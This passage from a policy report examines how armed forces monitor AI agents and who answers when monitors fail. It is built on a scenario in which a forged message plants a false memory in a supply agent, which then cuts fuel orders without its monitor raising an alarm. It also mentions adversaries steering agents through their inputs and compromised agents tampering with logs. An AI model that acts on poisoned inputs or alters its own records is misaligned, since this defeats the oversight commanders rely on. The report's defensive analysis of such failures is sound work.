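The evidence also needs an expiry date, so that someone has to renew the decision to field a system as the system changes. A brigade might accept its monitor's test results for 90 days, or until someone adds an agent, replaces the model or resets the baseline. Measured changes in behaviour could also trigger a new test. Medical regulators offer an alternative, which is to approve a limited range of a manufacturer's modifications in advance.

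It is less clear how much change should trigger a test. In the earlier example, a supply agent orders 100 litres less each day, and its 60-day moving baseline falls with its orders. If the brigade required a new test whenever the baseline moved by 4,000 litres, the first would come after about ten weeks. A limit of 1,000 litres would trigger a test sooner but might require tests after many harmless changes. Richard and colleagues identify how to choose such limits as a major unsolved problem.

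Someone must be responsible for any uncertainty the tests leave, such as how the brigade's monitor would handle false memories if nobody had tested it on them. The rules should also state what happens if nobody renews the evidence, because the expiry date has no effect if the agents carry on as before. One option is to require approval for every fuel order until the person responsible makes a decision. That person may extend the date under pressure, so an inspector should be able to see who extended it and on what evidence.

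### Counting the reports that officers reject

In the vignette on routine approval, an agent keeps proposing new tasks for units as their status changes. The agent's output, not the number of staff, determines how much each officer has to review. Officers have the least time to intervene when operations are busiest. If they approve almost everything, the agent is in effect making the decisions.

Richard and colleagues want rejections recorded with their reasons, but the count alone is hard to interpret. Suppose the brigade's monitoring agent makes 300 recommendations a month to close or escalate an alert, and officers reject six. That 2% rejection rate could mean that the agent was wrong six times and officers caught every error, or that it was wrong 30 times and they caught one in five.

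A second reviewer could distinguish the two cases by checking 60 of the accepted recommendations without seeing the officers' reasons. The reviewer should find no errors in the first case and about five in the second. At 15 minutes each, the checks would take 15 hours a month. Recorded reasons would also help, because an officer who writes "called the battalion" has used outside evidence, while "looks wrong" reveals little about what the officer checked.

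There is no single healthy rejection rate. In the earlier example with 101 alarms a day, a careful officer would dismiss about 99% of them as false. The rate also covers only what the monitor reports, so the brigade would still need to plant test anomalies and inspect the fuel tanks to learn what the monitor misses about the supply agent.

Richard and colleagues call human supervision the largest gap in testing, but they chose not to assess it. Doing so would require experiments on people, and they argue that nobody can judge whether officers trust a monitor too much until someone has measured how often it is right.

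That is a sensible limit for one review, but armies can test the software's supervisors without perfect measurements of the software. They can plant faults to test both at once. Until such tests exist, we can infer little from a promise of human oversight beyond the presence of a person.

### The audit of the Pentagon's responsible-AI work

CDAO, which leads Agent Network, also oversees the Pentagon's policy on Responsible AI, its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. GAO published an audit of this work on 14 October 2026. GAO reviewed offices, staff and plans, but did not test whether any AI system works.

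CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Officials said they were unlikely to fill the vacancies or increase staffing while the division was being restructured. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the posts date from a 2023 memo and include one for an AI ethicist.

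In February the Pentagon knew of 378 uses of AI in the department, or 126 for each of the three people, and officials thought the true number was probably higher. This ratio exaggerates the shortage, because the Army, Navy and other parts of the department have their own staff for this work. But they are supposed to get guidance from the central office, and they depend on it more when they lack experience with agents.

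The Pentagon's 2022 plan for Responsible AI contains 64 lines of effort, 29 of which were unfinished in April 2026. This count weights minor and important tasks equally, so it does not measure how much protection is missing. A council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials attributed the gap to other priorities, including work on generative AI. Four parts of the department told GAO that collaboration could have helped with problems they had during that period. The council has resumed meeting but has no charter that defines its duties or how often it must meet.

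Between June and August 2025, GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI system each. Seven respondents said that someone or something would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know. Four said their offices had not identified operational risks. GAO warns that ten cases cannot represent the whole department. The three respondents who did not know about monitoring may still work with systems that have it, but a person who doesn't know whether a monitor exists is poorly placed to answer for its failure.

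Two of the complaints could both apply to a brigade headquarters that bought a monitoring agent from a supplier and ran it on a classified network. The Marine Corps response said that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems. The Air Force response said that suppliers' proprietary models did not reveal enough about their data, algorithms or characteristics.

GAO recommended that CDAO give the council a charter and address the division's need for staff. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations, but they remain open and GAO set no date for completing them. GAO had earlier recommended that the Pentagon assign responsibility for identifying its AI workforce and set a timeline. That recommendation and GAO's earlier ones on AI collaboration were still open in May 2026, according to Bot Mutiny, and GAO has suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry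 them out.

The Pentagon has also cut the office that oversees operational tests. In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office to reduce its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and end contractor support within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. In his memo, he projected that the cuts would save $300 million a year and make the force more efficient. Staffing later partly recovered.

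Expiry dates for test evidence would give the remaining testers more work. If each of the 378 known uses of AI needed a new test every 90 days, the Pentagon would have to run more than 1,500 tests a year. Many of those uses are probably simple enough to need fewer tests, so the Pentagon could start with agents that can change their own memory or act without approval, but it would first need a reliable list of them.

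## Legal and ethical analysis: who answers when the monitor fails

Tests always miss some failures, so an army also has to decide who answers for them. Philosophers have argued for two decades about whether anyone can fairly be blamed for the actions of a machine that learns its own behaviour. Military lawyers have an older doctrine for commanders whose troops commit crimes, but courts developed it in cases about human troops, so applying it to a commander who relied on a monitoring agent is mostly inference.

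### Blame that falls on nobody, or on the nearest person

Andreas Matthias named the "responsibility gap" in a 2004 paper about learning machines. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person knows how it works and can control it. But a learning machine changes its own rules as it runs. Matthias concluded that nobody has enough control over such a machine to deserve the blame for everything it does, and that society must either give up these machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

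The brigade's supply agent fits only part of this argument. Its programmers did not write the false fact about the transferred vehicles, and they could not have predicted or controlled that particular error. But they had considerable control over this kind of error, because they chose to let the agent store facts from incoming messages without confirmation.

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous weapon that does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it, and asked who would be to blame. The programmers may have warned that the weapon could choose the wrong targets. The officer who sent it did not choose the target. Punishing the machine achieves nothing, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow believes a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that using such weapons would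 be unethical.

A monitoring agent can worsen Sparrow's problem of who is responsible when an autonomous weapon kills wrongly, even though the monitor itself kills no one. In their defense, the programmers can also say that the monitor was supposed to catch the weapon's mistakes, and the officer that it reported none.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that people were confusing several problems. The brigade's fuel shortage could involve all four of their gaps:

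- a culpability gap, if nobody did anything wrong enough to deserve blame for the stranded battalion;
- a moral accountability gap, if the watch officer cannot explain the low orders to the battalion because the officer doesn't understand them either;
- a public accountability gap, if the army cannot explain the failure to parliament because the supplier keeps the monitor's design secret;
- an active responsibility gap, if nobody thought beforehand that preventing such a failure was their job.

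Madeleine Clare Elish was more worried about blame that lands on the wrong person. Her term is the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, and the operator nearest an automated system can similarly absorb the blame and protect the system and its makers, even if that operator had little control. In the brigade, the watch officer is the most exposed, because the log shows that officer's name beside a closed alert about fuel. The case of the censured adviser on the Vincennes is less clear, since the correct altitude was on his own console.

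### Accepting responsibility in advance

One reply is that someone can volunteer to take responsibility. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a person of high enough rank could accept responsibility for an autonomous weapon before anyone uses it, as a condition of holding the post. For the supply agent, a general could sign a statement accepting responsibility for whatever the agent and its monitor do.

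Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, deny that there is a responsibility gap. They argue that "a chain of responsibility is always present" because people decide to build, buy and deploy every autonomous system. Michael Santoro, a professor of management, would divide responsibility among the people in that chain. In an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, he points out that armed forces already distinguish between mistakes, negligence and intentional wrongdoing. An engineer who followed established protocols in good faith bears a different kind of responsibility from an engineer who ignored a known fault or a procurement officer who skipped the checks.

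These replies are more convincing about the duty to explain a failure than about guilt for it. The general can promise in advance to explain what went wrong, put it right and resign if it is bad enough, but signing a form can't make the general guilty of something they neither knew about nor intended. Accepting responsibility in advance could therefore close the public accountability gap and much of the active responsibility gap, but not the culpability gap.

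That may be all the brigade needs. If everyone involved acted reasonably, no one should be blamed, but the army still owes the battalion an explanation. People made decisions at every stage, as Hepworth and colleagues point out, but this does not show that any of them knew enough to prevent the shortage. The volunteer also needs some power over the system. A general who accepts responsibility for a monitor but cannot change its settings or see its test results will be blamed for failures they had little power to prevent.

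### Why an agent is not a subordinate in law

Command responsibility makes superiors liable for failing to control their troops. Under Article 86 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a subordinate's breach does not absolve a superior who failed to take all feasible measures to stop it, if the superior knew of the breach or had information that should have enabled them to conclude that it was happening or about to happen. Article 87 requires commanders to prevent breaches, report them and make sure their troops know the law.

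Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, commanders can be liable for crimes committed by forces under their effective control. They are liable if they knew or "should have known" of the crimes and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent them, punish them or refer them for prosecution. The crimes must also have resulted from their failure to control the forces properly. The United States has not ratified the statute, but its military law also recognises command responsibility.

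All these rules assume a person below the commander who can commit a crime. The International Criminal Court can try only natural persons, and most crimes in its statute require intent and knowledge, neither of which an agent can have in the legal sense. A commander also can't teach an agent the law in the way Article 87 intends, or punish it. If an agent caused an unlawful death and no person had committed a crime, there would be no crime for which the doctrine could hold the commander liable.

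A commander who deployed an agent knowing that it would attack civilians could still be guilty as a perpetrator, which does not require a subordinate. In US military law, a court-martial can also try an officer for dereliction of duty, which includes negligence and does not require a war crime. Dereliction is the more likely charge over a fuel shortage. The hardest case is a commander who was careless with an agent that then killed civilians, because carelessness is generally not enough to convict someone as a perpetrator of a war crime.

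### Reports of "no anomaly" and unread alarms

The monitoring layer also affects command responsibility for crimes by human subordinates, because it shapes what the commander knows. Suppose soldiers in the brigade's transport company use its trucks at night to loot homes in a village, which is the war crime of pillage. The booking records show where the trucks went, but the monitoring agent checks volumes, not destinations, so the commander reads "no anomaly" every morning.

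The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia interpreted a standard close to Article 86 in the Čelebići appeal of 2001. A superior must have had information that put them on notice of possible crimes. The information did not have to prove the crimes, and the superior did not have to have read it, as long as it was available. But the judges would not punish a superior simply for failing to look for information.

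A prosecutor could argue that the booking records were available, since they were on the headquarters' own system and one search would have found the trips to the village. The defence would reply that a record among many thousands is not like an unread report on the commander's desk. An alert that the monitor raised but the filter held back would be closer to the unread report. The outcome would probably depend on how easily the commander could have found the information and whether they had a reason to search.

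The Rome Statute's "should have known" standard is stricter. In 2009, pre-trial judges in the case of the Congolese commander Jean-Pierre Bemba said that it requires superiors to take active steps to find out what their troops are doing, whatever information they already have. On that reading, a "no anomaly" result protects the commander only if it was reasonable to rely on it. Reliance would be easier to defend if testers had shown that the monitor could detect misuse of vehicles, and harder if the commander had heard complaints from the village or knew that nobody had included destinations. A commander who left out destinations to avoid knowing about the trips would be in a far worse position.

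A commander's responsibility for an unread alarm may depend on how reliable the alarm is. Suppose a better monitor does check destinations, but its alarms are as unreliable as those in the earlier base-rate example. The Yugoslavia tribunal held in the 2008 Strugar appeal that information puts a commander on notice only if it is alarming enough to justify further inquiry. A single alarm with a 0.9% chance of being real might not meet that standard. If a second, independent monitor flagged the same trip, the chance would rise to 47%, and ignoring both alarms would be very hard to defend. Ignoring even one weak alarm would also be very hard to defend if the commander could settle the matter by asking the company where its trucks had been.

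Judges would also want to know why nobody read the alarms. A commander who assigned one officer to examine 101 alarms a day, enough work for three people, knew that the reporting system would leave most of them unread, even without knowing of any looting. The law does not require that every alarm be read. When the International Criminal Court acquitted Bemba on appeal in 2018, the majority accepted that commanders may weigh advantages and disadvantages when choosing measures. A written rule on which alarms to examine first would be evidence that the commander had made such a choice, while a habit of closing alarms unread would be evidence of neglect.

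### Which rules reach software that only monitors

Other rules apply before any crime occurs. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires constant care to spare civilians in all military operations. People who plan or decide on an attack must also do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Article 36 requires states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be illegal in some or all circumstances.

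The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, requires weapon systems with autonomous functions to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the US government has described "appropriate" as a flexible term.

The table applies each rule to three kinds of monitor. The entries are interpretations, except that the directive plainly excludes systems that are not weapon systems.

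| Rule | Monitor of supply agents | Monitor of agents that suggest targets | Monitor built into an armed drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 57 | Only the general duty of constant care | Yes, if people rely on it to verify targets | Yes |
| Article 36 | Probably not | Arguable | Yes, as part of the weapon |
| Directive 3000.09 | No | Probably not | Yes, as part of the weapon system |

The middle column matters most because it covers software that can influence an attack without being part of a weapon. A targeting officer might treat the absence of a warning as verification. Under Article 57, this would be reasonable only if the monitor checks for the relevant error, such as an outdated record of what a building is used for. A filter that holds back a warning could also prevent the people running an attack from learning that they must stop it.

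CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that links detection to attack as a weapon system in its own right, which would require a new official definition. A monitor of targeting agents might then come under the directive. But nearly all headquarters software could contribute to an attack somehow, so the new definition would need a clear limit.

For weapon systems, the directive requires much of what a commander would want from a monitoring layer. Designers must use technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain. The system must give operators clear feedback on its status, and the armed services must monitor for changes that call for new tests. The Department of Defense also requires legal reviews when an armed service buys or modifies such a system, and commanders must use it in ways consistent with its testing and approval.

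None of this protects the brigade. The directive also excludes cyberspace capabilities, so it wouldn't cover an AICA that erased a healthy peer agent. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) says the directive mandates human involvement in all operational use of AI-based systems, but the directive's text is much narrower. A commander who believed the paper might assume that someone had checked the supply agent's monitor under the directive, which doesn't apply to that monitor.

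In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days of 5 June and reviewed every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, so anyone who relies on the 2023 wording should check for a later version.

The memorandum itself does apply to the supply agent, because it requires all AI that national security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. By that definition, a system whose monitor misses a fault for weeks is not very controllable. Agencies must also prevent companies from making material changes, without the government's knowledge and approval, to an AI system that troops depend on. This should stop a supplier from quietly changing a monitor.

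The memorandum is narrower on accountability. Commanders and agency heads remain "responsible and accountable", but the clause concerns free speech, ideological bias, surveillance, civil liberties and privacy. It does not settle who answers for an anomaly that the monitor misses, and the memorandum creates no right that an injured person could enforce in court.

National rules will differ within a coalition. An article on The Cove identifies three policy wordings among Australia's partners that are based on shared law. If an Australian brigade used an American supply agent, its commander could not assume that the American review had covered Australian questions.

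### When people should exercise control

Whether someone should answer for a failure depends partly on when they could have prevented it. Military writers disagree about the best time for people to intervene.

Santoro thinks human judgment belongs mainly at the design stage. He imagines soldiers who have heard that a white van may be a threat, then see one and must judge it by its movements, timing and surroundings. If these cues are systematic enough to guide a soldier, he argues, engineers can put them in a model. If the situation is too new for a model, a tired soldier under fire is unlikely to do better. Any decision also trades missed threats against harm to innocent people, and he wants political and military leaders to set that balance beforehand so that it doesn't vary with whoever is on duty. During operations, he wants people to watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong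 and leave individual decisions alone. This is close to Kott's argument against intervening while an agent fights malware.

By Santoro's argument, setting the threshold for the brigade's monitor is a decision about acceptable risk, so someone with the authority to accept that risk should make it. Weeks of low fuel orders are also the kind of pattern he wants operators to notice. But he argues against overrides by people who have no more information than the system, and the brigade's staff could get more by calling the battalion. His case against overrides is strongest when operators can't reach such an outside source.

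In another essay for the Modern War Institute, Burak Oktenli, who studies authority over autonomous systems, focuses on the moment just before an agent acts. He argues that if the agent finishes before anyone can intervene, it has in practice acted without authority, and the commander "owns the consequence but never owned the decision". He also warns that harmless steps can add up to a harmful sequence, and that an enemy who controls an agent's inputs can make it treat a forbidden act as allowed.

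His remedy is a mechanism outside the model that checks whether each action is authorized. Before a serious action, the system would pause for a limited time and abort if approval did not arrive. It could act alone when the stakes were low and the action was reversible, but a strike that risked irreversible harm would need a person's approval. For the supply agent, the mechanism could hold any change to a battalion's vehicle numbers until an officer confirmed it. The forged message would then have failed unless the officer approved the change without checking it.

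Inaction is a less safe default for supply than for weapons. If the system stopped ordering fuel whenever approval was late, the battalion would run out sooner. A better default would be the last order a person had confirmed. Oktenli also goes too far if he means that a fast action always lacks authority, since a commander can authorise a class of actions beforehand. For example, if the brigade commander allowed the agent to vary fuel orders by up to 10%, the corrupted agent's 15% cut would need approval.

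Annett and Giordano, of the US National Defense University, worry that in the meantime staff may infer a decision's results from the same AI system that filtered the information behind it, and come to treat the system's consistency as proof that it is right. This fits the brigade, where the supply agent's records agree with its orders because both contain the same false fact.

The second part of *Losing the Loop* sets out five levels of autonomy. Annett and Giordano call passive monitoring insufficient when people supervise a system that carries out tasks within limits, and they recommend active engagement through fixed points for intervention and enforced reviews. They also propose human checkpoints at defined thresholds and auditable logs of decisions. A checkpoint that depends on an alarm would not have helped the brigade, but a weekly comparison of the agent's figures with the battalion's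 own would have exposed the error within seven days. Someone has to actually make the comparison, because simply ordering people to verify had no effect in Skitka's experiments.

Hepworth and colleagues propose "meaningful human command" in place of the usual demand for "meaningful human control", which they think describes the wrong relationship between humans and machines. They define control as direct oversight with a real ability to intervene, which gives up much of the advantage of autonomy and can fail when an enemy jams the link. Under meaningful human command, the commander sets the purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and the machine acts within them, much as a junior officer does under mission command. Kate Devitt's earlier version of the idea borrowed from medicine. Commanders could write directives about what a system may do in situations they foresee, as patients can for their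 future care.

The best reason to accept this view is that it still works when nobody can reach the agent. The brigade commander could direct the agent to keep three days' fuel with every battalion and not to cut supplies based on one unconfirmed message. But the corrupted agent was already acting within the commander's intent, given the information it had. Hepworth and colleagues themselves judge that mutual trust, one of the principles of mission command, does not apply to machines. A commander can have confidence in an agent but still needs a way to find out when that confidence is misplaced.

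In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026) argues that commanders should treat agents as subordinates. He is a US Air Force cyber officer who runs dozens of agents at home to buy computer hardware, and he acknowledges that this hobby differs from war. A commander who delegates to a person shares accountability with that person, who must answer for their own actions. Tasks can also pass down a chain of agents, but "answerability does not follow". It stays with the commander who fielded them, even when one agent creates others and gives them tasks that no human wrote.

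This rule makes clear who must explain the fuel shortage, and it gives the commander a strong reason to ask beforehand what the monitor cannot detect. The rule is fair only if the commander has real control. Nichols accepts this, and wants units to control the models they use and to have a technical officer who retests them after retraining. The brigade uses a supplier's monitor and a threshold set by an agency, so its commander would answer for risks that other people chose.

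Calling agents subordinates could also mislead lawyers. Nichols uses the word to describe a way of organising work, not to extend command responsibility. The White House memorandum defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals, so software cannot be part of it.

Most of these proposals can work together. The main disagreement is whether a person can add anything during an operation, and that depends on whether they can get evidence the agent lacks. The brigade can call its battalion, so regular checks are worth the time. The owner of a phone under cyber attack probably has nothing to add in the few seconds available, and must rely on the design and on limits set in advance.

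### Who answers for the missing fuel

Suppose a vendor built the brigade's monitor, an integrator connected it to the headquarters' data, and a procurement agency official set its threshold. None of them knew about the forged message, and neither did the watch officer or the commander, but they knew different things about how such a message could get through.

| Person | Knew | Could have known | Could have done | Must explain |
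|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The monitor checks the size of orders, not the agent's memory | That a forged message would defeat it | Tested for this and warned buyers | The product's limits and tests |
| Integrator | Which records reach the monitor | That nothing compared the agent's vehicle numbers with the battalion's | Connected a second source | Why the check was missing |
| Threshold setter | Daily orders between 28,000 and 52,000 litres pass | That a lasting 15% cut would pass | Added a limit on the long-term average | Why that risk was acceptable |
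| Watch officer | One large order came before an exercise | That other orders were low | Called the battalion | Why they closed that alert |
| Commander | The briefing read "normal" | What "normal" left out | Ordered regular fuel checks | Why they relied on the layer, and the shortage itself |

The threshold setter had one of the best chances to prevent the shortage. A drop of 6,000 litres looks ordinary on any one day, but a 20-day average varies by only about 900 litres if the orders are independent. With the usual limit of three standard deviations, a monitor tracking that average would have raised an alarm about nine days after the agent began to order less. A real transfer would have raised the same alarm, but a call to the battalion would have confirmed the transfer.

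The watch officer had the weakest chance to catch the problem. The officer could always have called the battalion, but the only alert concerned a large order with a good explanation. Disciplining the officer for closing that alert would be a clear example of Elish's crumple zone. The commander had more freedom to act and owes the division an explanation whoever else was at fault, but owing an explanation doesn't mean deserving punishment.

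Santoro's distinction between mistakes and negligence shows that blame depends heavily on the facts. If the vendor had found in testing that forged messages defeated the monitor and left this out of the manual, most of the blame would move to the vendor. If the integrator had asked for the battalion's vehicle data and the brigade had refused, some of the blame would move back to the brigade. If a logistics officer had told the commander twice that the battalion was short of fuel, the commander could no longer rely on the briefing.

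All five may also have met a reasonable standard. If so, the army should pay for the damage and fix the monitor without looking for someone to blame. An explanation from the commander alone would be incomplete, because the commander can't say why the integrator left out the battalion's data. The contracts should therefore require the vendor and the integrator to give evidence and hand over their test records.

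### Records and named owners

Nobody could fill in that table after a real failure without records. Nichols wants each unit to preserve model versions, mission orders, the tasks that agents receive and every human intervention. An inquiry into a monitoring layer would need several more:

- the briefing exactly as the commander saw it, to establish what the commander knew;
- the alerts that the filter merged or held back, and the results of earlier tests, to establish what people could have known;
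- the time of each alert, and a list of who had permission to stop or change each agent, to establish who could act;
- the source of each fact in an agent's memory, to find the forged message.

The records also have to be trustworthy, since a compromised agent or a worried officer might change them. A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable. It uses hashes, which are short values that change if the data change. The system computes a hash for each new entry from that entry and the previous entry's hash. If someone later alters Monday's fuel order, the hashes for that entry and every later one no longer match.

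An intruder with full control of the log could recalculate all the hashes, so the brigade should regularly send the latest hash to someone else, such as division headquarters. If it did so every hour, the only entries the intruder could rewrite without leaving evidence would be those made since the last hash was sent. If jamming cut the link, the brigade could store the hashes on a separate device that can add records but not erase them, until the link returned.

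Such a log does not prove that its entries are true. The supply agent would record its false conclusion about the vehicles, and the log would preserve it. The headquarters therefore also needs records from other sources, such as the network's copy of incoming messages and the battalion's fuel readings.

Each threshold also needs a named owner. A post or an office is not enough, because everyone in the office can assume that someone else is watching the setting. For the brigade's fuel monitor, a public entry in the headquarters' register could name a major on the logistics staff and state that:

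- the monitor raises an alarm if a day's orders fall below 28,000 litres or rise above 52,000;
- it will miss a smaller change, even if the change lasts for weeks;
- nobody has tested it against false memories;
- the major may narrow the limits at once, but needs the procurement agency's agreement to widen them;
- the test results expire on a stated date.

The major and the agency official who chose the original limits would both sign the entry. The commander would either sign to accept the untested risk or refuse to use the agent until someone had tested it. Filters and baselines also need owners. When the major moves to another post, a successor should review and sign the entry before taking over, or the register will name someone who can no longer change anything.
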